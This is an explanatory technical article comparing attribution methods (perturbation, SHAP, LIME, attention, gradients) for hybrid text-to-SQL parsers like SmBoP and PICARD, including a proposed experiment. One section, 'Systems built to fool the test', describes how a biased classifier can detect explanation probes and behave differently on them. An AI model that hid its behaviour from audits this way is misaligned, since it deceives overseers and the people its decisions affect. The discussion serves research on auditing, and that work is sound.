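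BERT might also suggest "eldest", or "oldest" itself, and then the query should stay the same. Words that are easy to guess from their context may get low scores for this reason alone. Averaging over several replacements makes the score less dependent on one guess but requires more runs. Publishing the replacements also lets readers see whether a high score came from a word with the opposite meaning.

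BERT's suggested replacements may not be worth the trouble. Pham and colleagues published mixed results in 2022, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues later found no measurable benefit over a fixed substitute such as an empty string. In their main experiments, they deleted the units instead. But their inputs were paragraphs and news articles, and losing one word probably does more damage to a 12-word question than to a text of that length.

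### Choosing an output measure

The simplest measure is exact match, which is 1 if the new query is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. The alternatives treat the same change quite differently. Suppose the original condition is `age ≥ 60` and the rest of the query stays the same:

| Condition after the rerun | Exact match | Match ignoring values | Text similarity | Same database result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
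| `age ≥ 70` | No | Yes | High | Only if no actor is aged 60 to 69 |
| `age ≤ 60` | No | No | High | Only by coincidence |
| `60 ≤ age` | No | No | Fairly high | Yes |

Exact match is over-sensitive to values that the system copies from the question. Replacing "60" with any other number changes SmBoP's query and gives "60" the highest possible score. The query does depend on that word, but the score would be the same whether only the number changed or the rest of the query changed too. To distinguish these cases, we can report one measure for the query with its values blanked out and another for the values alone.

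Text similarity has the opposite weakness, since changing a single character can reverse the meaning of a condition. Comparing database results avoids both problems, and Ning and colleagues used this method to decide which queries were wrong. However, it makes the scores depend on the data. If every actor in the table is over 70, changing "60" to "70" doesn't change the result. Two unrelated queries can also match because both return an empty table.

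Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared six output measures for ordinary text. One of them, Log Prob, requires the model's probabilities. It is the average log-probability of the original output's tokens when the model reads the changed input:

(1/ℓ) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here y is the original output, ℓ is its length in tokens, and x is the changed input. The other five measures need only the output text. Sim compares embeddings of the two outputs, and BERTScore matches each token in one output with similar tokens in the other. BARTScore and the closely related SUMM use a second language model to estimate how probable the original output is, given the new one. Log NLI uses a model that judges whether one text follows from another.

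Some of these measures rank words in nearly the same way. On news summaries by the model DistilBART, the rank correlation between word scores was 0.95 for BARTScore and SUMM and 0.91 for Sim and BERTScore. Log Prob agreed less with the other five measures, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.58. Its rankings did well when the researchers judged them by a different measure, so they recommend it whenever probabilities are available. Among the text-only measures, BERTScore was one of the two closest to Log Prob.

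In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought BERTScore explained the model better and 35% chose Log Prob. This is evidence of plausibility more than faithfulness, because participants could see the highlighted text but not what had determined the summary. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a similar caveat.

For a hybrid system, Log Prob has to come from the whole system. If an analyst takes it from the transformer before the mask, the reruns again measure only the transformer. The original output may also have no usable score after a perturbation. In SmBoP, this happens if `age` falls out of the starting beam, and in PICARD, if a token of the original query falls out of the top two. For a related reason, Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume access to the logits of the entire vocabulary, since a perturbation can make the original tokens very improbable. Measures that need only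 the final output do not have this problem.

### How many runs it takes

Leave-one-out takes 12 reruns for a 12-word question, in addition to the original run, against 4,096 runs for exact Shapley values. The study by Ning and colleagues used 200 questions with an average of 12 words, which would give these totals if every question had exactly 12:

| Method | Runs per question | Runs for 200 questions |
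|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 12 | 2,400 |
| Deleting every word and every pair | 78 | 15,600 |
| Regression with 10 runs per word | 120 | 24,000 |
| Shapley values from 128 random orders | at most 1,410 | at most 282,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 4,096 | 819,200 |

Ning and colleagues did not show how they arrived at millions of calls for DIN-SQL with GPT-4, but the figure is realistic for exact Shapley values. DIN-SQL queries GPT-4 several times for each question, and with four calls per run, 819,200 runs make about 3.3 million calls. Uneven question lengths raise the number further, since each additional word doubles the number of runs for that question. If half of the questions had 8 words and half had 16, the average would still be 12, but exact Shapley values would take about 6.6 million runs. LIME also needs many runs with its default settings, which use thousands of samples however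 short the text is.

The same study would have taken roughly 10,000 calls with leave-one-out. The number of calls required therefore ruled out the most thorough methods for GPT-4, but not all perturbation methods.

There are also cheaper approximations. The regression in the table follows C-LIME, a variant of LIME by Monteiro Paes and colleagues that uses only 5 or 10 runs per unit and never changes more than two or three units at once. A variant of SHAP called L-SHAP considers only changes to a unit's close neighbours. To compare methods, they deleted the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of the text, and measured the drop in the output measure. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where more is better:

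| Model and task | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, short news summaries | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, short news summaries | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| Flan-UL2, longer news summaries | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, question answering | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's method for text, had at least as many runs as the others. Leave-one-out did surprisingly well for the simplest of the four methods. But the test itself deletes text, which favours methods that score units by deleting them. Articles may also contain fewer backup words, like "oldest" and "age", than a database question does.

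L-SHAP can miss such pairs. In "Who is the oldest singer by age?", "oldest" and "age" are three words apart. With a neighbourhood of two words on either side, L-SHAP never deletes both words together when it scores either one, so both get 0, as they do with leave-one-out.

The sliding window that Naudot and colleagues propose has a related flaw, since it can give words that contribute equally different scores only because of their positions. It computes exact Shapley values for a few adjacent words at a time, keeps all the words outside the window, and averages the results for each word. With a window of four words, only the last window contains both "oldest" and "age". "Oldest" also appears in three earlier windows, where it scores 0, so its average is 1/24. "Age" appears only in the last window and gets 1/6, even though the two words contribute equally.

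Random orders avoid this dependence on position. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, compared sampled Shapley values with exact ones in three simulated tasks small enough to compute in full. With 128 orders, the average error stayed below 0.03 and the rank correlation above 0.89. Text may need more or fewer orders, depending on the number of words and how much they interact.

Long inputs need a coarse first pass. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) scores whole documents first, then the sentences in the important documents, then the words in the important sentences. It also reuses outputs from earlier runs as guesses for later ones, because the model can check a guess faster than it can write a new answer. These and other optimizations reduced the time for word-level scores from hours to minutes. A database question is too short to need a coarse pass, but a schema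 with hundreds of columns does need one. An analyst could score the tables first and then only the columns of the tables that matter.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* describes a 2026 method that explains an answer without calling the model. The researchers first train a separate network on the model's prompts and answers to distinguish real pairs from mismatched ones. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that fit a given part of the answer. If the training answers came from a complete hybrid system, the scores could also reflect that system's rules. But the paper describes its results as observational, because the method doesn't change the input to check a particular answer. It also scores whole sentences, and most database questions are only one sentence long.

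Another option that takes little compute is to ask the model which parts of the input it relied on. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rank parts of news articles by their importance for its own summaries, its rankings scored 10.5 and 13.5 on two datasets, against 12.7 and 14.1 for C-LIME. The smaller model Granite 3.3 did much worse than C-LIME on Log Prob, scoring 9.5 against 18.9 and 7.1 against 17.3. In a hybrid system, the model's ranking also couldn't account for what a filter did to its output afterwards.

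### Inputs that could not occur

A system might fail on "Who is the singer by?" because the sentence is ungrammatical, and that failure would show little about how much the missing words matter.

*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) studies the problem of impossible inputs in tables of data, where they can be defined exactly. In its example, a model rejects a loan application from a 35-year-old whose life stage is "middle". Kernel SHAP simulates a missing feature by filling in values from other applicants, so it can combine the age of 35 with the life stage "older" from a 63-year-old. Scores based on such combinations made life stage the most important feature, at 0.23. RelShap allows only combinations that obey the rules of the database. Since age determines life stage, life stage then scored zero and age ranked first.

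The change in ranking does not show which answer is better, so Lee and colleagues also built a predictor with a known answer. It depends only on whether the applicant is over 50, except on impossible inputs, where life stage also affects its output by an amount that they could increase. Kernel SHAP used impossible inputs for 31.8% of its subsets, and it ranked life stage first more often as that effect grew. Two methods that estimate realistic values reduced the share of impossible inputs to about 5% but still ranked life stage first for many applicants. RelShap used no impossible inputs and always ranked age first.

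Kernel SHAP arguably described the predictor correctly, since the predictor does react to life stage on some inputs. Those inputs matter when testing how the software handles corrupted data, but someone who wants to understand decisions about real applicants can ignore them.

RelShap's approach would suit perturbations of a schema. An analyst who deletes a table should also delete its columns and the links to them. English questions have no comparable list of rules, so the alternatives are to use fluent replacements or to change only a few words at a time, as C-LIME does. Changing only a few words limits the damage to the question but can miss groups of redundant words. If any one of four words is enough for the system, only deleting all four reveals that it needs one of them.

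Broken sentences are also less of a problem for database search than for other uses, since people type fragments like "singer oldest" into search boxes. An analyst could check the system's logs to see how common such fragments are.

### Outputs that vary at random

A chatbot often gives different answers to the same prompt, and so does a text-to-SQL system that samples its queries. Suppose a system returns the original query 80% of the time, and ten words in the question have no influence. If an analyst deletes these words one at a time and reruns the system once for each, every word has a 20% chance of getting a score of 1 because the query happened to change. On average, two of the ten words will look essential, and the chance that at least one will is 89%.

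Randomness also undermines the guarantee that Shapley values add up correctly. The calculation uses most subsets several times, sometimes with a plus sign and sometimes with a minus sign, and these terms cancel only if v(S) is the same each time. Naudot and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails when every use involves a new random run. Storing the first result for each subset and reusing it restores the guarantee and requires fewer runs, but the noise remains because an unlucky first result stays in the calculation.

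Averaging several runs reduces the noise. In the example with 80% agreement, 100 runs per changed question would bring the standard error of each average down to 0.04, but would take 100 times as much compute. Rerunning only the unchanged question a few times takes less compute and shows how much the output varies without any perturbation. Greedy decoding or a fixed seed removes the variation, but the scores then apply only to that setting. SmBoP always keeps its highest-scoring trees, so its output varies little between runs on the same question.

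Two 2026 papers deal with random outputs in other ways. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* runs a model 500 times on the same prompt and explains the most frequent answer. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* explains the variation itself. One language model finds ambiguous phrases in the prompt and a second proposes clarifications. A third answers the prompt with different combinations of phrases clarified, and a fourth groups the answers by meaning. The method then measures the entropy of these groups, which is high when the answers are spread over many meanings. A phrase gets a high Shapley value if clarifying it makes the answers agree more. For database questions, an analyst could group queries that return the same result to find which phrase a user should reword.

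### Systems built to fool the test

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a biased classifier can hide its bias from both methods by recognizing the artificial inputs they produce and behaving differently on them. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks. This kind of deception would be easy to add to a hybrid system, because a filter in front of the transformer could send altered inputs to an unbiased model.

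The same thing could happen without any intent to deceive. If a system corrects users' questions before processing them, the corrector may restore a word that the analyst deleted, and the word will seem unimportant. The score is right for the system as a whole, which works without the word in its input, but it doesn't show that the transformer ignores the word.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend that someone other than the developer compute the explanations, choose the changed inputs and be allowed to run the system many times. Replacements that read like ordinary questions are presumably harder to detect than deletions. Ning and colleagues didn't have to worry about any of this because they retrained SmBoP themselves from its published code.

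### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, raise a more basic objection to two advertised properties of attribution methods, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

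The main theorem concerns someone who uses a feature's score to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near an input, for example whether the output rises or falls when the feature increases. For any complete and linear method and any decision rule based on its scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the share of correct alarms and specificity the share of correct all-clears, both for the least favourable models. A rule that catches 80% of the cases it should catch may then raise false alarms in 80% of the others. Someone who ignores the scores and guesses at random can do equally well.

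The proof works because these scores also depend on how the model behaves far from the input. With one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the integrated gradients score is f(1) − f(0). One function rises steadily from 0 to 1. Another rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both get a score of 1, but a small increase in x at the input raises the first function and lowers the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any moderately flexible class of models, including ordinary neural networks, always contains such pairs.

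Worst cases may not be typical, so they also ran experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but all the methods were about as good as guessing on images.

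The theorem assumes features that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few discrete values. Deletion-based scores treat each word as either present or absent, which gives it only two values, so the theorem may not apply to them directly. But Shapley values for words are ambiguous in a similar way. A second system could have a graded output measure to which "singer" always adds 2/3 and "oldest" and "age" always add 1/6 each. Its Shapley values would be the same as those in the singer example, but deleting "oldest" would lower the measure by 1/6, whereas in the original system it changes nothing. A Shapley value of 1/6 is therefore not enough to predict the effect of deleting the word.

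This objection concerns how some methods summarize the reruns. It applies to integrated gradients as much as to SHAP, so it gives no reason to return to gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. An analyst can delete "oldest" and run the system once to see whether it still returns the same query. Testing whether "oldest" and "age" can each compensate for the other's absence also requires a run without "age" and a run without both words.

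## What experiments comparing the methods found

Researchers have compared attention, gradients and perturbation on plain transformers, with mixed results. Ning and colleagues studied a hybrid system but tried only perturbation. No published study seems to have compared all three methods on a system with grammar rules or bottom-up search, so the existing studies give only indirect evidence about how well attention and gradients explain such systems. Several of these studies also measure plausibility instead of faithfulness.

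### SmBoP and the words people marked

Ning and colleagues sampled 200 questions from Spider, of which SmBoP had answered 140 correctly and 60 incorrectly. Two annotators who knew SQL read each question with its correct query and marked the words that contribute to the query. Their agreement was fairly good, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58 (both are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance).

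The researchers then ranked the words of each question by their perturbation scores and computed the keyword coverage:

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

H is the set of words the annotators marked, and M is the set of K words with the highest scores. If the annotators marked six words and four of them are in the top K, coverage is 4/6, or 0.67. The paper defines K in one place as the number of marked words in the question and in another as a fixed number from 1 to 20. The published averages use fixed values.

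Ning and colleagues tested plausibility on a hybrid system, SmBoP. They did not check whether the top-ranked words affected its output more than other words did.

Average coverage was 0.491 for the top 6 words and about 0.776 for the top 12. Ning and colleagues call this partial alignment and describe the second figure as consistent with SmBoP's 70% accuracy on the sample. But coverage rises with the number of top words counted, so some number will match almost any accuracy.

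A comparison with random rankings is more informative. In a question of n words, a random ranking covers K/n of the marked words on average, however many words people marked. The questions averaged 12 words. The table shows what random rankings would achieve if every question had 12 words, and if half had 8 and half had 16:

| K | SmBoP's perturbation scores | Random, all 12 words | Random, half 8 and half 16 |
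|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.138 | 0.083 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.231 | 0.167 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.563 |
| 8 | 0.601 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.698 | 0.833 | 0.813 |
| 12 | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.875 |

Only the top few words matched the annotators' choices more often than random words would have. From about K = 6, coverage was no better than chance, and at K = 10 it was clearly worse. This is odd because any question of 12 words or fewer should have full coverage at K = 12, whatever the ranking. A ranking that also contained punctuation or names from the schema would produce this shortfall, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether this one did.

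In the study's main result, coverage was higher when SmBoP's query was correct, and the difference was significant at every K (p = 0.00015 at K = 6). Ning and colleagues conclude that SmBoP's errors correlate with a mismatch between the words it relies on and the words people consider important.

Question length could produce the same pattern. At K = 6, a random ranking covers on average 60% of the marked words in a 10-word question but 40% in a 15-word question. If SmBoP fails more often on long questions, which seems likely, wrong queries would have lower coverage even with random scores. Subtracting K/n from each question's coverage, where n is the number of words in the question, or comparing only questions of equal length, would remove this effect.

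Low coverage is also hard to interpret, because the annotators marked words that matter for the correct query, while the perturbation scores explain the query SmBoP returned. If SmBoP leaves out the condition on `age`, "older" may have had no influence on that query, and a faithful score for the word would be low. Coverage would then be low because the query was wrong, and it wouldn't show why SmBoP made the mistake.

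Ning and colleagues found no significant difference in coverage between 13 types of error. They write that they labelled "all 40 incorrectly solved tasks", although their sample contained 60. With either number, some types must have been very rare. Average coverage ranged from 0.19 for errors in `LIMIT` clauses to 0.34 for errors in `LIKE` clauses. Of the 431 wrong SmBoP queries in the wider study, only one had a `LIMIT` error and two had a `LIKE` error. The test could hardly have found a difference, because each of those averages probably comes from one or two questions.

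### Twelve methods on code generators

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger plausibility study, *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, on six language models that write Python functions from short descriptions. The models are plain transformers, without a grammar mask or filter. Two programmers marked the important words in 1,138 task descriptions, and a third checked 164 of them. The average description had 29.6 words, 7 of them marked as important.

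The researchers compared six ways of adding up attention weights, four gradient methods and two perturbation methods, SHAP and BERT masking. BERT masking replaces one token at a time with BERT's best guess, has the model write the code again, and scores the token by how similar the old and new code are. It is similar to the method Ning and colleagues used on SmBoP.

The next table shows agreement with the programmers for the top 5, 10 and 20 tokens, averaged over the five open models (all except GPT-4). Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha. The attention and gradient scores come from the stage when the model writes the code. These scores usually agreed slightly better with people than scores from the reading stage.

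| Method | F1, top 5 | F1, top 10 | F1, top 20 | Alpha, top 5 | Alpha, top 10 | Alpha, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 45.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Input-times-gradient | 38.3% | 47.9% | 49.2% | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Plain saliency | 37.5% | 46.7% | 49.0% | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Attention, all layers | 33.2% | 46.4% | 51.0% | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
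| Attention, last layer | 30.9% | 47.2% | 51.4% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Attention, first layer | 26.9% | 43.4% | 50.5% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Picking 5 words at random from a description of average length would give an F1 of about 20%, so first-layer attention was only slightly better than chance with 5 words. BERT masking had the best F1 throughout.

Kou and colleagues state that BERT masking also had the best alpha for the top 5 and top 10 tokens, but in their own figures for the top 10, input-times-gradient scored 0.31 and BERT masking 0.26, slightly below last-layer attention. For the top 20, BERT masking had the lowest alpha of all twelve methods. Its lead therefore depends on the measure and the number of tokens counted.

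Scores also varied widely between models. Last-layer attention from the reading stage had a top-5 F1 of 51.7% on CodeParrot, better than BERT masking's 46.9% on the same model, but only 7.8% on GPT-J. CodeParrot also solved the fewest tasks of the six models, 3.6%, so close agreement with people's keywords evidently doesn't require a model that can do the task.

With BERT masking, GPT-4 had the lowest agreement with the programmers, at 30.0%, against 44% to 47% for the other models. Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may reason about tasks differently. But with SHAP, GPT-4 had the highest agreement of the six, at 31.7%, so the apparent difference between GPT-4 and the smaller models may come from the attribution method.

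BERT masking may also have an advantage unrelated to the model it explains. It tends to give low scores to words that are easy to guess, such as "the" and "of", which people also mark as unimportant. This could explain why five rather different models had nearly the same top-5 F1, between 44.3% and 47.1%. SHAP used only 50 perturbations per description, fewer than two per word on average, so its scores were probably noisy.

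Kou and colleagues also asked 22 students, who averaged more than five years of programming experience, to rate highlighted descriptions for eight tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. The students rated SHAP's agreement with their own view at 5.13, input-times-gradient's at 4.59 and attention's at 3.62. They rated how well SHAP explained the model's success or failure 0.59 points higher than input-times-gradient and 1.26 higher than attention. The paper describes the attention scores as coming from the last layer in one place and from all layers in another.

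These ratings conflict with the comparison based on marked words. The user study used CodeGen, on which input-times-gradient had a top-10 F1 of 49.2% and SHAP had 41.1%. So even two tests of plausibility on the same model can rank the methods differently. The user study didn't include BERT masking, which had the best F1.

Finally, the researchers examined 211 incorrect programs by CodeGen and GPT-4 to see whether BERT masking scores could explain the errors. They considered 57 (27%) explainable: 54 of CodeGen's 172 errors and 3 of GPT-4's 39. One description asked for a function that matches an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but CodeGen's program required at least one "b". None of the words in "followed by zero or more" scored among the highest.

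In 25 of the 57 cases, however, the right word had a high score and the model still used it wrongly. For example, "bell" scored highly in a task about Bell numbers, but the program computed factorials. That leaves 32 errors, or 15%, in which an important word had a low score. Kou and colleagues don't report how often important words had low scores when the program was correct. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how many of the 32 errors the scores explain.

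### Faithfulness tests on plain transformers

Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Large Language Model-Based Neural Semantic Parsers*, tested faithfulness on text-to-SQL. Their parser, a T5-base model trained on Spider, wrote queries without grammar rules. They compared attention with four perturbation methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and two adaptations for generated text, LERG_L (based on LIME) and LERG_S (based on Shapley values). For the attention scores, they took a plain average across heads of the decoder's last-layer attention to the input. They did not test a gradient method.

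The experiments used two deletion tests. The necessity test removed the highest-scoring part of the input and measured how much the perplexity of the output rose. Perplexity is low when a model gives the output a high probability, so a large rise means that the removed words mattered. The sufficiency test kept only the highest-scoring part, and a low perplexity was better.

On a plain text-to-SQL transformer, LERG_S did best on both tests, with Kernel SHAP close behind. Attention was less faithful than these two perturbation methods but more faithful than two others, LIME and LERG_L.

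LIME did worse than attention, which is more striking because deletion tests may favour perturbation methods such as LIME. The attention method used was also crude and did not correct for value vectors or uninformative heads.

Rai and colleagues also judged 17 of 20 LERG_S explanations plausible when the query was correct and 14 of 20 when it was wrong. They judged the rest partially plausible. The difference is in the same direction as in the SmBoP study, but it is only three explanations.

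Explanations are unlikely to help people notice mistakes if most explanations of wrong queries look reasonable. Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, tested this with 97 people who had no programming background. Each participant judged whether 30 answers from a T5-base parser were correct. Those who saw only the model's confidence were right 60.4% of the time, and those who also saw words highlighted by LERG_S were right 59.9% of the time. Someone who accepted every answer would have been right 56.7% of the time. The highlights didn't help these users judge the answers, though they may still have been faithful to the model.

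Huang and Chan compared gradients with the other two families as well, although not on database queries. When high-scoring words were most likely to stay in the text, the families did about equally well. The table gives each method's average for the two models (higher is better):

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.493 | 0.461 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.504 | 0.467 |
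| Value Zeroing (perturbation inside the model) | 0.495 | 0.463 |
| ReAGent (perturbation of the text) | 0.459 | 0.419 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 |

ReAGent replaces words with suggestions from another language model, much as Ning and colleagues' method does. It was the weakest of these methods apart from random scores. Its results probably suffered because Huang and Chan limited its number of trials to save compute, and because their test sets embeddings to zero instead of replacing words. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a method is more faithful just because it is black-box. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained.

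How a test changes the text can reverse its result. *ICE* (2026) tested attention and gradients by deleting words and by filling the gaps with retrieved text. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate was 86.4% when words were deleted and 42.6% when the gaps were filled. Attention did better than gradients on short reviews, and the two were close on long ones. Database questions are also short, but length alone isn't enough to predict which method would do better on them.

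Gradients can also do well on real failures. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports a perturbation test on 60 failures of plain language models. Simple gradients had a fix rate of 96.7%, and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network using special rules, reached 100%.

The models had no grammar rules, validity filters or bottom-up composition, so these components can't have caused the differences. If Ning and colleagues are right, adding such components should make attention and gradients worse explanations than they already are. If perturbation outperformed attention by the same margin on SmBoP, that would therefore not support their argument.

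### The closest recent work

The closest test of a selection step was done inside a transformer. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks. Like beam search, the router keeps some options and drops the rest, and gradients don't capture this selection.

Nguyen applied integrated gradients to answers to 60 questions and tested completeness. The median error was 121% of the change in the output with 50 steps along the path, and was still 47% with 200 steps. Keeping the router's original selection fixed along the whole path reduced the 200-step error to 17%, so the router's discrete choices were the main source of the error.

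The integrated gradients scores still ranked the tokens usefully. They beat random rankings for 91% of the output tokens in deletion tests and for 78% in tests that restored tokens one by one. The size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with how well a ranking performed (−0.26 and −0.22).

The argument against gradients in hybrid systems calls for caution, because gradients can miss a discrete step and still rank parts of the input well. However, a router chooses between networks that may do similar things, so a different choice may barely change the output, whereas the query has to change when PICARD rejects a token.

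*The Interpretability Analysis of the Model Can Bring Improvements* (Zhang, 2025) describes a hybrid text-to-SQL system. Neural networks predict the parts of a query, and a separate step runs candidate queries and discards those that fail or return nothing. Zhang used LIME to check the predicted conditions. For a question about "Ralf Schumacher racing over 53 laps", the system had extracted "Ralf Schumacher racing" as the driver's name. LIME gave "racing" a score of −0.34 and "ralf schumacher" a score of 0.25, which suggested that the name was just "Ralf Schumacher".

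But Zhang perturbed only the input of the BERT-based classifier and didn't rerun the filter, so the LIME scores leave out the filter's effect. On WikiSQL, a dataset of simple questions about single tables, 87.7% of the queries from Zhang's system matched the reference, compared with 87.1% for the next best system. Zhang's system included several other improvements, so these figures don't show how much LIME contributed. Zhang also didn't compare LIME with another attribution method.

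Other recent papers address related questions. *AttnLink* (2026) uses attention to select tables and columns for text-to-SQL. It prompts a language model to copy one relevant name, then measures the attention from the end of the prompt to each candidate name. Like Shao and Nakashole's experiments, it aims to predict which names the correct query needs. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) found that black-box Shapley scores gave less credit to irrelevant material in code-generation prompts than random scores or a language model's own ratings did. It didn't compare them with attention or gradients. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) studies a pipeline of models and rules, but it divides credit among the components rather than the input words.

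### The missing experiment

A direct test would use the same parser with its rules on and off. T5 with PICARD is a good candidate because an analyst can switch the filter off without retraining the model. Both versions would answer the 1,034 questions in Spider's development set with the same beam size. The analyst would then score the words of each question in several ways:

- attention weights, both raw and corrected for value vectors
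- gradients of T5's ordinary log-probabilities
- gradients of a score that takes the filter into account, such as the margin over the best rival that passes it
- perturbation of T5 alone
- perturbation of T5 and PICARD together
- random scores

To test faithfulness, the analyst would delete the one, two or three highest-scoring words, rerun the version under test and record how often the query changes. A higher share means a better ranking. Let P be this share for perturbation of the version under test and G the share for attention or for ordinary gradients. The quantity of interest is

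Δ = (P_on − G_on) − (P_off − G_off)

Suppose that with the filter off, perturbation changes the query 60% of the time and gradients 50%. If the figures are 60% and 35% with the filter on, the gap has grown from 10 to 25 percentage points, so Δ is 15 points and the filter has made gradients comparatively worse. If the gap is still 10 points, Δ is zero and the weakness of gradients is unrelated to the filter. Measuring the change in the gap also removes some of the advantage that deletion tests give perturbation methods, provided that advantage is similar with the filter on and off.

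Scores from perturbing T5 alone are an important control. If they are as poor as the gradient scores when the filter is on, the likely problem is that both methods leave out the filter. If they are as good as scores from perturbing the whole system, including the filter made little difference, and the gradients must have failed for some other reason, such as saturation.

The analyst should report results separately for the questions on which the filter changed the query. Without PICARD, about 12% of T5-3B's queries failed to run, or roughly 124 of the 1,034. An effect of 25 percentage points on those questions would shrink to 3 points in the overall average. The filter could also matter on other questions. Deleting a word might lead T5 to name a column that doesn't exist, and PICARD might then steer it back to the original query, so the deletion would change the output only with the filter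 off.

The analyst would need to choose the measure in advance. Nguyen found a correlation of only 0.57 between rankings based on a token's logit and rankings based on its log-probability. Nguyen also distinguishes between recomputing the probability of the original output and generating a new output. For a hybrid system, generating a new query is better, because the filter may leave the original query without a usable score. Repeating the test with words replaced instead of deleted would show whether the result depends on deletion, as it did in *ICE*.

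Agreement between the methods would not adequately replace these reruns. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared several methods on features inside a language model and found that how closely the methods agreed with one another did not track how closely they matched the features' measured causal effects.

Beam size should vary as well, because PICARD's benefit depends on it. According to *CAFE* (2026), a framework for evaluating systems with several components, testing components separately can miss such interactions. Running the parser with and without the filter, each at beam sizes of one and four, would separate the two effects. Computing leave-one-out scores for 12-word questions would take about 12,400 reruns for each of the four versions, and the deletion tests would add more. That is a modest number for a model the size of T5-base.

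SmBoP would be harder to test this way. Its training never lowered the scores of trees that the type rule forbids, so switching the rule off afterwards could fill the beam with those trees. An analyst would have to train a second SmBoP without the rule, and the two parsers would then differ in their learned weights as well as in the rule.

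## Finding which component decided the output

Suppose a developer deletes "older" from the actors question and SmBoP's query loses its condition on `age`. This shows that the word matters, but not how it affected the query. Deleting it may have lowered the learned score for `age`, or raised the scores of other trees, which then pushed `age ≥ 60` out of the beam. In a different system, a hand-written rule might respond to "older" directly. Depending on the cause, the developer might retrain the network, change the beam or edit the rule, but the word's perturbation score would be the same in all three cases. To choose between these repairs, the developer has to examine the components separately.

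### Switching a component off

The simplest experiment is to run the question with and without the word, each time with a component on and off. The invented numbers below describe a text-to-SQL system that samples its queries and has a rule that if the question contains "older", the query may use no numerical column except `age`. Each cell gives the number of queries, out of 100, that contain the condition `age ≥ 60`.

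| | Rule on | Rule off |
|---|---|---|
| With "older" | 90 | 50 |
| Without "older" | 50 | 50 |

With the rule on, deleting "older" lowers the count by 40, which is the score that black-box perturbation would give the word. With the rule off, deleting it changes nothing. The transformer therefore ignores "older" here, and the word acts only through the rule. The difference between the two effects is called the interaction:

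(90 − 50) − (50 − 50) = 40

If the counts with the rule off had also been 90 and 50, the interaction would be zero, because the word would have the same effect with or without the rule. A negative interaction means the component makes up for the missing word. For example, if the counts were 90 and 90 with the rule on but 90 and 50 with it off, the black-box score would be zero even though the transformer depends on "older".

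The analyst has to decide what "off" means for each component. A filter like PICARD can be left out, but a search procedure needs a substitute, such as a beam size of one. For SmBoP's string matches, the analyst could give every pair of positions the "no match" vector. The network may behave oddly without a component it was trained with, as SmBoP probably would without its type rule. Testing every combination doubles the number of runs with each additional component, so testing one word together with three components takes 16 runs.

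Switching a component off can also show that it does harm. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) had six language models write TypeScript programs with and without a checker that rejects tokens leading to syntax or type errors. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, Qwen-2.5-32B at the least random setting solved 82.3% of the problems without the checker and 72.3% with it. The much smaller Gemma-2-2B's score fell from 35.7% to 32.0%.

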